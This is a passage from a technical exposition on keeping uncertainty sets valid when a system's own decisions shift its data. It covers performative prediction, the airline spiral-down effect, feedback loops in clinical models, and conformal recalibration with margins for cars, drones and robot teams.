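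The method is also fast enough to use. Constraints that the solver generated for one situation remain valid for the next, so it reuses them. On a network of 600 nodes, reusing constraints and reformulating the worst-case problem reduced the average solving time from 105 minutes to 4. A network of 10,000 nodes took 34 minutes.

### Choosing between a window, an adaptive level and a conditional set

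A builder should first check whether observable covariates explain the change. If travel times rise with rain, a conditional set can widen before the first wet morning, whereas the other two methods react only after errors occur. The builder needs enough past cases of each kind of situation and should measure coverage separately for each. The relationship between covariates and outcomes must also stay the same, and a set conditioned only on rain does not account for delays caused by roadworks.

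When no covariate explains the change, the choice of method depends on whether the builder can justify a numerical limit on how fast conditions could plausibly drift. Traffic that grows with a city's population may have such a limit. If there is one, using a window of recent data or giving older data less weight, with an allowance for drift, provides a guarantee for every round. Both methods also work for ambiguity sets. If a single failure would be catastrophic, the builder needs either a drift limit or a set that contains everything physically possible.

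An adaptive level suits changes of unknown size if the system learns quickly whether each set missed and can tolerate several misses in a row. It can also be combined with the other two methods, since its long-run bound holds for any forecast and any rule for computing the quantiles. Gibbs and Candès used it with a window of 1,250 days in their volatility test. A driver could condition the set on rain, calibrate it on the last 100 days and use the adaptive level to handle the roadworks. Separate levels for weekdays and weekends give each group its own guarantee, but a weaker one. After 1,000 days with a step size of 0.05, the bound for weekends is about 0.07.

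## How a system's own decisions can break its updated set

Most methods for handling drift rely on recent data, which were collected under the system's previous decision. If a new decision changes the conditions that produce the data, an uncertainty set that fits the recent data perfectly can fail as soon as the system acts on it.

### From a policy to the data it brings about

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) gave this problem its standard form in *Performative Prediction*. They write $\mathcal D(\theta)$ for the data distribution that results when a model with parameters $\theta$ is in use, and they call the function $\mathcal D(\cdot)$ the distribution map. If $\mathcal D(\theta)$ is the same for every $\theta$, the system does not influence its data.

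A system with policy $\theta_t$ collects data from the distribution $\mathcal D(\theta_t)$, builds an uncertainty set from the data, and solves the robust problem to get a new policy $\theta_{t+1}$. Outcomes then come from $\mathcal D(\theta_{t+1})$, for which the set has no guarantee.

Sensitivity limits how far apart the two distributions can be. Perdomo and colleagues call the map $\varepsilon$-sensitive if, for every pair of policies,

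$$W\big(\mathcal D(\theta),\mathcal D(\theta')\big)\ \le\ \varepsilon\,\|\theta-\theta'\|_2,$$

where $W$ is the Wasserstein distance and the right-hand side measures the size of the change in policy. Consider a road whose travel time is $20+25s$ minutes, give or take 2, where $s$ is the share of drivers that a routing service sends there. Changing the share from $s$ to $s'$ moves every travel time by $25(s'-s)$ minutes, so the sensitivity is 25 minutes per unit of share. One extra percentage point of drivers adds a quarter of a minute.

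The bound has to hold for every pair of policies, including those the system has never tried. On a road that flows freely until it is half full and then jams, the sensitivity depends on the steep part of the curve, where traffic jams, but data from quiet mornings cover only the flat part, where it flows freely. Perdomo and colleagues also assume that deploying the same model at two different times produces the same distribution, which excludes both drift and reactions that build up gradually.

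### A routing service that breaks its own promise

Suppose the routing service promises drivers at most 34 minutes on this road. It does not have the formula for the travel time. The only alternative takes 40 minutes, so the service tries to send as many drivers down the road as its promise allows.

1. At the start, the uncertainty set runs from 18 to 47 minutes, which covers every time the road can produce. The worst case is above 34, so the service makes no promise and sends only a tenth of the drivers, as a trial.
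2. With $s=0.1$, the road takes 22.5 minutes on average, and the service observes times between 20.5 and 24.5.
3. After months of such data, the service shrinks its set to that range. The worst case is now 24.5 minutes. Nothing in the robust problem links the travel time to the share of drivers, so the promise appears safe for any share, and the service sends everyone.
4. With $s=1$, the road takes between 43 and 47 minutes. Every driver arrives at least 9 minutes later than promised, and later than on the alternative road.

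The set was accurate under the old decision but not under the new decision it was used to make. Sampling error did not cause the failure, because the set contained exactly the travel times that the road produces with a tenth of the drivers. Keeping the wide set from the first step would have prevented it.

The safeguards for drift react too late or not at all. The ranges 20.5–24.5 and 43–47 do not overlap, so the running intersection becomes empty on the first day of the new policy, but by then every driver has made the trip. A drift allowance would help only if it covered a jump of 22.5 minutes in one day.

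Adaptive conformal inference does better in theory, because its bound on the long-run miss rate holds for any sequence of outcomes, including one that the system causes. Suppose the forecast stays at 22.5 minutes and the target is a miss on 10 per cent of days. Whenever the radius exceeds 11.5 minutes, the upper end of the set is above 34 minutes, so the service sends only the trial group and the set covers the outcome. On all other days it sends everyone and the set misses. In the long run the set misses on one day in ten, as intended. But the service promises 34 minutes only on those days, and it breaks the promise each time.

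The failure may also develop slowly. *Decision-Dependent Stochastic Optimization* (He, Bolognani and colleagues, 2025) studies data sources that move gradually towards the state a decision eventually produces. In one example, a political party adjusts its programme to opinion polls while the programme itself shifts opinion. The party can sample today's opinions, but its result depends on where opinion settles.

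Drivers might take time to follow the service's advice. If the travel time closes a tenth of the remaining gap each day, the slowest trips take 33.7 minutes on the fifth day after the change and 35 minutes on the sixth. A five-day trial of the new policy would find no trip longer than promised, even though the average is rising towards 45 minutes.

### Reactions, hidden outcomes and self-confirming estimates

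Drivers on a crowded road slow each other down unintentionally, but people can also react to a decision rule deliberately. *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (Mahrous and Di Pietro, 2026) gives an example in which applicants change their recorded features to get a better score from a linear model with weights $\theta$. If changing the features by a distance $r$ carries a penalty of $cr^2$, the best response is to shift them by $\theta/(2c)$. Halving $c$ doubles the shift, so the same model can have a larger effect where features are easier to change.

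Some reactions to a prediction change the outcome but not the features. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) gives the example of predicting heart disease from a patient's age and smoking history. The prediction can defeat itself by leading to treatment that prevents the disease, but it cannot change the patient's history. Perdomo and colleagues describe the opposite case, in which a bank charges a risky borrower a high interest rate, which makes default more likely.

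*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, covers both self-defeating and self-fulfilling predictions. In a system that updates its uncertainty set, the fault is easier to detect when the prediction is self-defeating, because outcomes move away from it and start to fall outside the set, which can trigger an alarm. If the prediction is self-fulfilling, outcomes move towards it and the new data appear to confirm the set.

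Suppose that 5 per cent of a group of borrowers default at the normal interest rate and 15 per cent at a high rate. A bank that believes the risk is 15 per cent charges the high rate and sees 15 per cent default. As records accumulate, its confidence interval narrows around that figure. The interval is correct for the high rate, but the bank would be wrong to use it as evidence about the normal rate. The driver who never tried road A had a wide set that reflected the lack of data, whereas the bank's long record gives it a narrow set even though it has no data on the normal rate.

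Decisions can also prevent a system from observing outcomes. For example, a bank never learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid. In *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) prove that retraining only on accepted cases can go as wrong as the range of permitted models allows, even if nobody reacts to the decisions.

The proof uses two types of applicant, $x=-1$, who make up 90 per cent of the population, and $x=1$. All of them would repay. The model gives an applicant a repayment probability of $1/(1+e^{-\theta x})$, with one parameter $\theta$ between 0 and some limit $B$, and the bank lends when $\theta x\ge 0$. With complete records, the best fit is $\theta=0$, which accepts everyone, because raising $\theta$ would improve the fit for the second type but worsen it for the much more common first type.

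If the bank starts with a positive $\theta$, however, it lends only to the second type and sees only their repayments. A larger $\theta$ always fits these records better, so retraining sets $\theta = B$. With $B=5$, the model gives applicants of the first type a repayment probability of 0.7 per cent, although all of them would repay. Retraining again changes nothing, because the bank still sees no repayments from the first type.

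Shops face a similar problem with unmet demand. A shop that stocks 100 units cannot sell more than 100, so a set built from its sales never extends above 100, even if demand often reaches 120. *Censored Data Forecasting* (2024) examines exponential smoothing, a standard forecasting method that ignores this limit. After a stockout, the method underestimated demand, the stock level fell, and lost sales accumulated. The paper calls this result unrealistic because an inventory manager would correct the forecasts by hand. A fully automatic system lacks that correction unless someone builds it in.

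In all these cases, the outcome under a new decision can differ from what the records show. The valve controller described earlier did not have this problem because its choice of opening did not change the unknown parameter.

### How much coverage a change of decision can cost

Mahrous and Di Pietro limit the damage with an inequality based on the total variation distance. This is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event:

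$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)=\sup_A |P(A)-Q(A)|.$$

Let $C$ be a conformal set with target coverage $1-\alpha$, calibrated on held-out data from the old distribution $\mathcal D_{\text{old}}$. For an outcome from the new distribution $\mathcal D_{\text{new}}$,

$$\Pr(\text{the set } C \text{ contains the new outcome})\ \ge\ 1-\alpha-\mathrm{TV}(\mathcal D_{\text{new}},\mathcal D_{\text{old}}).$$

Once the calibration data have fixed the set, "the set contains the outcome" is an event, so its probability changes by at most the total variation distance. Averaging over the calibration data proves the result. The same argument works for any set the system builds from old data, whatever method it uses.

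Mahrous and Di Pietro apply the inequality to a bank that lends to every applicant whose credit score is at least $\theta$, on a scale from 0 to 1. Receiving a loan changes an applicant's probability of default by $\lambda$. The change can go either way, because a loan supplies cash but also adds debt. Moving the threshold from $\theta$ to $\theta'$ affects only the applicants with scores between the two values. If the density of scores is at most $B$, the share of such applicants is at most $B|\theta-\theta'|$, so

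$$\mathrm{TV}\big(\mathcal D(\theta),\mathcal D(\theta')\big)\ \le\ \lambda B\,|\theta-\theta'|,$$

where $\lambda$ now stands for the size of the loan effect, whatever its sign.

With a loan effect of 0.2, a density of at most 2 and a threshold moved by 0.1, the decision changes for at most 20 per cent of applicants. The distance is at most $0.2\times 2\times 0.1=0.04$, so coverage can fall from 90 per cent to 86 per cent. Only the applicants whose decision changed lose coverage. If their coverage was 90 per cent before, it can drop to 70 per cent, but a bank that monitors only average coverage would see a fall of 4 points.

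In this simplified model, applicants do not change their scores in response to the threshold, and the bank can observe the relevant outcome for everyone, including those it refuses. If refused applicants' outcomes are missing, the bank calibrates on a different distribution from the start, and the inequality must also include that distance.

On the congested road, the old and new ranges of travel times do not overlap, so the total variation distance is 1 and the inequality allows coverage to fall to zero, which it did. After a smaller change, coverage can fall without the service breaking its promise. If the service had raised the share from 0.1 to 0.2, the times would have moved to between 23 and 27 minutes. Assuming that times are spread evenly over each range, the distance would have been 0.625, and the old set would have covered only 37.5 per cent of trips instead of all of them. But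 no trip would have taken more than 27 minutes, so the service would have kept its promise.

Total variation ignores how far outcomes move. If travel times varied by only 6 seconds either way, sending an extra 0.8 per cent of drivers would move the whole range by 12 seconds. The total variation distance would be 1 and the old set would miss almost every trip, although few drivers would notice the delay. The Wasserstein distance would be 0.2 minutes, which is also the most that the average travel time could rise. A small sensitivity, as Perdomo and colleagues define it, therefore limits the rise in average costs but does not by itself prevent a loss of coverage. This is why Mahrous and Di Pietro define sensitivity with total variation.

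### The spiral-down effect in airline booking

Airline booking is the best-studied example of a system whose updates make its own estimates worse. Airlines sell similar seats at different fares and reserve some for customers who will pay more. The number reserved is called the protection level. Once only that many seats remain, the airline stops selling the low fare.

A common method, Littlewood's rule, chooses the protection level $\ell$ so that

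$$\Pr(\text{high-fare demand}\le \ell)=1-\frac{f_2}{f_1},$$

where $f_1$ is the high fare and $f_2$ the low one. At this level, the expected income from holding back one more seat equals the income from selling it cheaply now. The protection level is thus a quantile of demand, which the airline estimates from past flights, much as conformal calibration takes a quantile of past errors.

Cooper, Homem-de-Mello and Kleywegt (2006), in *Models of the Spiral-Down Effect in Revenue Management*, study an airline that estimates high-fare demand from high-fare sales, when some customers would pay the high fare but take the low fare whenever it is available. If the airline offers more low-fare seats, it sells fewer high-fare seats and lowers its estimate of high-fare demand. It then reserves fewer seats for high-fare customers, which makes still more low-fare seats available.

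*The Spiral-Down Effect in Revenue Management* (Eijken, 2009) gives a numerical example, modelled on theirs, of a flight with 60 seats and exactly 50 customers, all of whom would pay 400 but prefer to pay 100. The rule sets the protection level at the 75th percentile of past high-fare sales. The airline starts with the best possible level, 60.

| Flight | Protection level | High-fare sales | Low-fare sales | Revenue |
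|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 50 | 0 | 20,000 |
| 2–4 | 50 | 40 | 10 | 17,000 |
| 5–16 | 40 | 30 | 20 | 14,000 |
| 17–64 | 30 | 20 | 30 | 11,000 |
| 65–256 | 20 | 10 | 40 | 8,000 |
| 257–1,024 | 10 | 0 | 50 | 5,000 |

Until flight 1,025, high-fare sales are always 10 below the protection level, because each flight has 10 more seats than customers. From then on, the protection level is zero and revenue stays at 5,000. The observed "demand" never exceeds the level set to cover it, so an auditor who checked only coverage would find no failures on any flight, even though revenue fell by three quarters.

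The spiral occurs only when the model ignores customers' choices and is repeatedly updated from the resulting sales. As Eijken points out, missing records are not the cause in this example, because the airline observes every customer. The feedback does not always lower the level. If there are exactly as many customers as seats, any starting level up to the capacity does not change. If there are more customers than seats, the level rises until everyone pays the high fare, which is the best result for the airline.

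The direction in which the protection level moves also depends on the forecasting method. In another version, the airline fits a normal distribution with a known variance, and average observed demand equals the current protection level. The level then spirals down if the low fare is more than half the high fare, and up if it is less. Eijken notes that low fares are often at least half the high fare in practice.

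*Models of the Spiral-Down Effect in Revenue Management*, an earlier paper by the same researchers (Kleywegt, Cooper and Homem-de-Mello, 2004), simulates random demand for a flight with 100 seats, where the low fare is 70 per cent of the high one. On average, 50 customers who want only the low fare arrive first, then 50 who would take either, then 50 who want only the high fare. The best protection level is 95, but the airline's mistaken model gives 70 without updating. When the airline updated the level from sales, it spiralled down from 100 to its worst possible value. Updating was therefore worse than keeping the mistaken level of 70. Ignoring random variation, the airline would earn the equivalent of about 91 high fares per flight at that level, compared with 70 at the bottom of the spiral.

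In Eijken's simulation, extending Littlewood's rule to allow for customers who switch fares reduced the spiral but did not remove it. He also warns that avoiding the spiral should not be the main aim, because a method can avoid it and still earn little. *A maximum entropy joint demand estimation and capacity control policy* (2010) proves that its protection levels converge to the best level when sales records hide unmet demand, provided the underlying demand distribution is discrete and stays fixed.

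The evidence for the spiral comes from mathematical models and simulations, although Kleywegt and colleagues write that some practitioners know the effect. In *Network Revenue Management under a Spiked Multinomial Logit Choice Model*, Cao, Kleywegt and Wang give evidence from actual airline bookings for the customer behaviour behind it, reporting that customers choose the cheapest available fare class unexpectedly often. *Revenue Optimization with Price-Sensitive and Interdependent Demand* (2025) still lists the spiral among the main weaknesses of models that treat demand for each fare as independent.

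### Evidence from learned systems

Retraining a model can create feedback in hospitals, because doctors act on its predictions to prevent the predicted event. Suppose that 40 per cent of patients with a warning sign would develop kidney failure without extra treatment, and that treatment halves the risk. A model flags these patients, the staff treat them, and 20 per cent develop kidney failure. A model retrained on these records estimates the risk at 20 per cent. If the hospital raises an alarm only above 30 per cent, patients with the warning sign no longer get the extra treatment, and their risk returns to 40 per cent.

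Vaid, Sawant and colleagues simulated such effects in *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models* (2023). They used 130,000 critical-care admissions at two American health systems, according to OR Manager's *Study evaluates the effectiveness of predictive AI in healthcare settings, identifies shortcomings* (2023). They simulated retraining a model after use, building a new model after another had been in use, and running two models at once. They found that models predicting kidney injury and death could impair their own performance and each other's, according to ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023).

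The study used real patient records but simulated the effect of the predictions on care, so it shows that retraining can do this kind of damage but not how often it happens in hospitals. In Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?*, Vaid recommends that health systems keep track of the people predictions have affected. In the kidney example, such a record would let the hospital separate treated from untreated patients before it retrains.

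There is still little evidence from real deployments. In 2025, *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* described the same mechanism as an under-recognised threat but noted that few hospitals had put such models into use. In 2026, *Prospective validation and real-time implementation* reported on a deployed model that predicts death after surgery. The model ranked patients by risk slightly less well than it had in the original study. Clinicians had acted on its output in some cases, so it is hard to tell how much of the decline, if any, came from this mechanism.

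Their actions could have changed the outcomes and so lowered the measured accuracy. But the original study included both outpatients and inpatients, while the new one covered surgical inpatients, and this difference could also explain the decline. Although the result comes from actual use, it does not show that feedback caused the decline.

The lending experiments have a similar limitation to the hospital simulation. Perdomo and colleagues start from a real data set but model how people respond, and Mahrous and Di Pietro describe their credit-scoring test as semi-synthetic. These experiments can show that a method behaves as the theory predicts for a given reaction, but not how strongly real applicants react.

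### Why more data from the old policy does not help

More observations under one policy make estimates for that policy more precise, but they may contain no information about what would happen under another. On the congested road, suppose the service knows that the average time has the form $a+bs$ but not the values of $a$ and $b$. When a tenth of the drivers take the road, even unlimited data establish only that $a+0.1b=22.5$, which many pairs of values satisfy.

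| Time on an empty road, $a$ | Effect of all drivers, $b$ | Average at $s=0.1$ | Average at $s=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22.5 | 0 | 22.5 | 22.5 |
| 20 | 25 | 22.5 | 45 |
| 17.5 | 50 | 22.5 | 67.5 |

Xue and Sun (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Performative Prediction*, give the general version. They consider data of the form $Z_0+A\theta$, where $Z_0$ is the outcome under a baseline policy and the unknown matrix $A$ contains the effects of the policy's parameters. If $\mu_k$ is the average outcome under policy $\theta_k$, the data imply only that

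$$A(\theta_k-\theta_0)=\mu_k-\mu_0$$

for each policy that the system has tried. Repeating an old policy makes the averages more precise but adds no new equation. A system with ten adjustable parameters needs data from at least eleven policies that differ in independent directions before it can determine all the effects, even if the relationship really is linear.

Additional data from the old policy can do harm. They narrow the set, which makes the optimiser more likely to make a larger change, and they slow the correction that follows. Suppose the routing service has 1,000 days of records at 22.5 minutes on a route, sends everyone that way, and then updates an average that weights all days equally. If trips now take 45 minutes, the average needs 1,046 more days to rise above 34. Averaging over only the most recent days would reveal the problem much sooner, but still only after the service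 had broken its promise.

Data from a second policy are far more useful because they let the service estimate both $a$ and $b$. If the service spends 100 days at a share of 0.1 and another 100 at 0.2, and the noise is uniform between −2 and 2 minutes, the average travel time at each share has a standard error of about 0.12 minutes. The prediction for a share of 1 has a standard error of 1.4 minutes, about twelve times as large, because the service must extrapolate far beyond the shares it has tried. That figure also assumes that travel times rise linearly with the share, which would be false for a road that jams when half full.

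Retraining often produces such changes in policy without any planned experiment, but their effects are easy to confuse with drift. If roadworks that add 5 minutes to every trip begin on the day the service raises the share from 0.1 to 0.2, the average rises by 7.5 minutes instead of 2.5, and the service would estimate $b$ at 75 instead of 25. If the service alternated between the two shares from day to day, the roadworks would affect trips under both, which would remove most of this error.

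## Adding a margin for the effect of each change in decisions

The routing service broke its promise because it used travel times observed under one policy to choose a very different one. It could have kept the promise by widening its uncertainty set before each change by the most that the change could move travel times. This would have required an upper bound on how sensitive travel times are to the policy, which data from a single policy cannot provide.

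### The routing service with a margin

When the service sent a tenth of drivers down the road, the slowest trip took 24.5 minutes. Suppose it now assumes that raising the share by $\Delta s$ lengthens every trip by at most $L\,\Delta s$ minutes. The slowest trip at a new share $s$ then takes at most $24.5+L(s-0.1)$ minutes. The largest share that keeps this within the promised 34 is

$$s=0.1+\frac{9.5}{L}.$$

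The true sensitivity is 25 minutes per unit of share, but the service does not know this.

| Assumed sensitivity | First new share | Slowest trip (minutes) | Later shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5 | 0.86 | 43.5 | None that the new data support |
| 25 | 0.48 | 34 | 0.48 |
| 50 | 0.29 | 29.25 | 0.385, 0.43 and so on towards 0.48 |

With the correct value, the service moves to 0.48 in one update and only just keeps its promise. If it assumes 50, it moves to 0.29 and then, after measuring again, to 0.385. Each update closes half the remaining distance to 0.48, so the service comes within one percentage point after six updates. Assuming too high a value slows the service's progress but never breaks the promise.

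If the service assumes 12.5, it jumps to a share of 0.86, and drivers arrive up to 9.5 minutes later than promised. The service cannot use the new data to certify a lower share either, because it adds a margin for any change, up or down, and 43.5 minutes is already too long without one. It has to return to a share it has already tested, such as 0.1.

### Recalibrating in every episode

*Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) turns this idea into a general method for machines that move among people or other machines. Its main example is a car that plans a path past a pedestrian, whose movements depend on what the car does.

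A fixed forecast gives the pedestrian's position at each time step. The uncertainty set is a tube of radius $r$ around the forecast, containing every path that stays within $r$ of it at all times. The planner looks for the sequence of controls that minimises the objective while keeping the car at a safe distance from every path in the tube. This sequence is the policy, and the car does not revise it during a run. The method works in episodes.

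1. Start with a radius $r_0$ that is large enough to be safe, and compute the policy $\pi_0$ for it.
2. Run the current policy $\pi_j$ many times. For each run, record the error, which is the largest distance between the forecast and the actual path.
3. Take a high quantile $q_j$ of these errors, as in ordinary conformal calibration.
4. Set the new radius to $r_{j+1}=q_j+M_{j+1}$, where $M_{j+1}$ is the margin for the change in policy.
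5. Solve the planning problem for the new radius to get $\pi_{j+1}$, and return to step 2.

The quantile $q_j$ is valid only for the policy that produced the errors. To find the margin, Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues compare two runs with the same starting positions and the same random influences but different controls. If the controls differ by at most $d$ at every step, the car's path changes by at most $A_T d$ and the pedestrian's by at most $\beta_T d$, where

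$$A_T=L_{Xu}\left(1+L_{Xx}+\dots+L_{Xx}^{T-1}\right)$$

and

$$\beta_T=\left(1+L_{Yy}+\dots+L_{Yy}^{T-1}\right)\left(L_{Yu}+L_{Yx}A_T\right).$$

Here $T$ is the number of time steps. Each constant $L$ limits how much the next position of the car ($X$) or the pedestrian ($Y$) can change per unit change in the car's position ($x$), the pedestrian's position ($y$) or the control ($u$). The proof bounds the gap between the two runs step by step. Each step multiplies the gap between the pedestrian's positions by at most $L_{Yy}$ and adds at most $(L_{Yu}+L_{Yx}A_T)d$.

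The error in any run can therefore rise by at most $M_{j+1}=\beta_T d$. If $q_j$ covers 90 per cent of runs under the old policy, $q_j+M_{j+1}$ covers at least 90 per cent under the new one.

A limit on the average movement, such as the sensitivity defined by Perdomo and colleagues, is not enough to set the margin. An average delay of one minute could come from one trip in thirty taking half an hour longer, and a margin of one minute would not cover that trip.

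The method also assumes that reactions depend only on the current policy. A builder who can bound drift or gradual learning between episodes can add that bound to the margin. If the planning problem has no solution at the new radius, the system needs a fallback, such as the initial policy.

### Solving for the margin and the policy together

The margin depends on how much the next policy differs from the current one, and the next policy depends on the radius, which includes the margin. The new radius must therefore satisfy

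$$r_{j+1}\ \ge\ q_j+\beta_T\,\|\pi^*(r_{j+1})-\pi_j\|_\infty,$$

where $\pi^*(r)$ is the best policy for radius $r$ and the norm is the largest change in the controls at any time step. One option is to search for the smallest radius that meets this condition. This "implicit" solver tries a radius, solves the planning problem, checks the inequality and narrows the range by bisection. Each attempt requires a complete solution of the planning problem.

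The "explicit" solver replaces the search with a formula. It assumes that the policy changes by at most $L_U$ per unit change in the radius. The product $\kappa=\beta_T L_U$, called the closed-loop gain, then limits how much the errors can grow per unit change in the radius. The condition becomes $r_{j+1}\ge q_j+\kappa|r_{j+1}-r_j|$, and for $\kappa<1$ its smallest solution is

$$r_{j+1}=\begin{cases}\dfrac{q_j+\kappa r_j}{1+\kappa} & \text{if } q_j\le r_j,\\[2ex] \dfrac{q_j-\kappa r_j}{1-\kappa} & \text{if } q_j>r_j.\end{cases}$$

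Suppose that the gain is 0.25, the current radius is 2 metres and the measured quantile is 1 metre. The new radius is 1.2 metres, which is the measured 1 metre plus a margin of 0.2 metres for a change of 0.8 metres. If the next quantile is 1.35 metres because of sampling error, the radius rises to 1.4 metres. It exceeds the measured value because widening the set also changes the policy.

The second formula fails when the gain is 1 or more, because each extra metre of radius could then add a metre or more to the errors. The first formula still holds, so the guarantee covers shrinking the set but not widening it again.

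### When the radius settles

A radius $r^*$ is stable if the policy computed for it produces errors whose 90 per cent quantile is again $r^*$. Let $e_j$ be the distance between $r_j$ and $r^*$, and let $\eta_j$ be the difference between the measured quantile and the true one. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues prove that

$$e_{j+1}\ \le\ \frac{2\kappa}{1-\kappa}\,e_j+\frac{1}{1-\kappa}\,|\eta_j|.$$

The first factor is below 1 only if the gain $\kappa$ is below 1/3. If it is, and the measured quantile is never wrong by more than $C$, the radius ends up within $C/(1-3\kappa)$ of the stable value. At a gain of 0.25, this bound is $4C$.

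The limit of 1/3 is sufficient but not necessary, and it comes from the steps that widen the set. For steps that shrink it, the factor is $2\kappa/(1+\kappa)$, which is below 1 for every gain below 1. A system that starts with a very large radius mostly takes steps that shrink the set. Safety does not depend on convergence, because the guarantee for each episode holds whether or not the radius settles.

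### How many runs an episode needs

The guarantee has two levels. With confidence $1-\delta$ over the calibration data, the next policy is safe in at least a share $1-\alpha$ of its runs. To reach this confidence, the method calibrates at a stricter error rate than $\alpha$,

$$\bar\alpha_j=\alpha-\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n_j}},$$

and takes the error at position $n_j(1-\bar\alpha_j)$, rounded up. For 90 per cent coverage with 95 per cent confidence, $\bar\alpha_j$ is positive only if there are at least 150 runs.

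The later paper *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (Cherenson and Panagou, 2026) calculates the position exactly from the binomial distribution and needs only 29 runs. The table compares the two rules with ordinary conformal calibration, which reaches 90 per cent only on average over calibration samples.

| Runs | Ordinary calibration | Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues | Exact binomial |
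|---|---|---|---|
| 29 | 27th smallest error | None | 29th |
| 150 | 136th | 150th | 142nd |
| 200 | 181st | 198th | 188th |
| 1,000 | 901st | 939th | 916th |

The exact rule gives the same guarantee with a smaller radius, and the difference is much larger for stricter targets. Stricter targets matter because a car that comes too close to a pedestrian in one run out of ten is not safe enough. For a target of 99.9 per cent, the first formula needs about 1.5 million runs per episode, while the exact rule needs 2,995.

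The failure probabilities add up over updates. If each update has a 5 per cent chance of failure, the union bound on the chance of any failure reaches 100 per cent after 20 updates and gives no guarantee for the whole sequence. For 95 per cent confidence in all 20 updates together, the builder can allow each a failure probability of at most 0.25 per cent. The minimum number of runs then rises from 150 to 300, or from 29 to 57 with the exact rule.

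A system without a fixed lifetime can use the declining schedule of Aigner and colleagues. The hundredth update then needs 636 runs under the first formula. Raising the confidence level therefore adds fewer runs than tightening the safety target, but each run is a real deployment of the current policy.

### Experiments with a pedestrian and with drones

In the first simulation, a car has 50 time steps to reach its goal and must keep a distance of at least 0.8 from a pedestrian. The pedestrian walks in a straight line but moves away from the car, more strongly the closer the car comes. The forecast leaves out this reaction by design. Each episode had 1,000 runs, with a target of 90 per cent and a confidence of 95 per cent.

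With the margin, the radius fell from its maximum and settled near 0.78, the cost of the car's path fell, and coverage stayed at the target. Both solvers reached the same final radius, but in episode 3 the implicit solver's radius was larger (0.80 against 0.78). This is surprising because, for the same data, the explicit formula should never give a smaller radius than the implicit solver. The gain used in the formula may have been slightly too low, or the search may not have found the smallest radius.

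When the system recalibrated without a margin, coverage dropped to almost zero in the early episodes and recovered only once the radius had stabilised. At the largest radius, the car stays far away and hardly disturbs the pedestrian, so the errors are small and the system shrinks the set. The car then drives closer, and the pedestrian steps aside.

Two rules that never recalibrated kept a radius of about 0.54. Their paths had lower costs, but their coverage was close to zero. Low coverage does not necessarily mean more danger, since a pedestrian can leave the tube by stepping away from the car. A pedestrian who stepped towards the car would be a harder test.

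In the second simulation, one drone flies to a goal among five others. The assumed gain was 0.6, so the theorem does not guarantee convergence, but the radius still fell from 8 metres to 3.82 after one update and to about 1.02 after five. For the first update, the measured quantile was about 1.31, so the formula gives $(1.31+0.6\times 8)/1.6=3.82$. Since the radius later fell below 1.31, the other drones must have deviated less from the forecast as the first drone flew more directly. The first drone's reward rose from 1.6 to 2.68.

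This experiment provides little evidence on whether the margin is needed. No collisions occurred under any rule, even without a margin, because the other drones had learned to avoid collisions and hardly changed their behaviour. Each episode's estimate also rests on 100 test runs. If the true collision rate were 3 per cent, there would still be about a 5 per cent chance of seeing no collisions in those runs.

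The calibration also has a gap. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues computed a separate quantile for each of the five drones and used the largest. This covers each drone in 90 per cent of runs, but in the worst case it covers all five at once in only 50 per cent. Measured coverage stayed above 90 per cent, probably because, with 200 runs per episode, each quantile was already the 198th smallest error. Calibrating on the largest of the five errors in each run would close the gap.

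### Controllers that react during a run

In practice, most controllers respond to what they measure rather than follow a plan fixed in advance. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to two common kinds of feedback controller, one that keeps a machine inside a safe region and one that brings it to a target state. Both use an approximate model of the machine and allow for a model error of up to $r$. Here the system causes the shift without any pedestrian, because a new controller takes the machine into states where the model is more or less accurate.

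In one of their examples, calibration makes a safe system unsafe. The state $x$ starts at a random value between 0 and 1 and must not fall below 0. The model predicts that an input $u$ changes the state at the rate $u$, but the true rate is $-(1+x)u$, so the model has the direction wrong.

1. The calibration policy applies a constant input of −0.3. The state rises, and every run is safe.
2. With a run length of 2, the 90 per cent quantile of the model error is about 1.34, and the new controller uses this as its margin.
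3. Near $x=0$, the controller applies an input of 1.34, which according to the model pushes the state up by enough to absorb the error. In reality, the input pushes the state down.
4. Every run leaves the safe region, except with probability zero.

At $x=0$, the predicted rate is 1.34 and the true rate is −1.34, so the model error is 2.68, twice the margin. A larger margin would not help, because the error there is always twice the margin. The gain is therefore at least 2, and the condition for widening the set has no solution. The method cannot repair this controller, but with a correct sensitivity bound it would not certify it.

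When the gain is below 1, the update formulas are the same as before. The radius again converges if the gain is below 1/3. With confidence $1-\delta$, the next controller keeps the machine safe over the whole run for at least a fraction $1-\alpha$ of random starting states. The stabilising version gives the same kind of guarantee that the machine stays within a shrinking distance of the target.

The true dynamics, the model and the controller must change smoothly, and every run must stay within a known bounded region. If the first margin is not safe, the guarantee starts only with the second controller. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues demonstrate the method on three case studies.

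### Teams of robots

When several robots work together, changing one robot's margin can change the errors of all the others. Cherenson and Panagou divide the team into classes, such as ground and aerial robots, and give each class its own margin. They treat a whole mission as one observation, because the errors of robots on the same mission depend on each other. Twenty missions with five robots each therefore count as 20 observations, not 100.

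The builder decides how many robots per class may exceed their margin. If at least four out of five must stay within it, the score of a mission is the fourth smallest of the five errors. The new margins $r_c$ must satisfy

$$r_c\ \ge\ q_c+\kappa_c\,\|r-r_j\|\quad\text{for every class } c,$$

where the norm measures the change in all margins together. Suppose there are two classes, both with a gain of 0.3, a current margin of 2 and a measured quantile of 1. With the ordinary straight-line distance as the norm, the smallest equal margins are 1.30. A single class on its own could go down to 1.23, so each class needs extra room for the change in the other.

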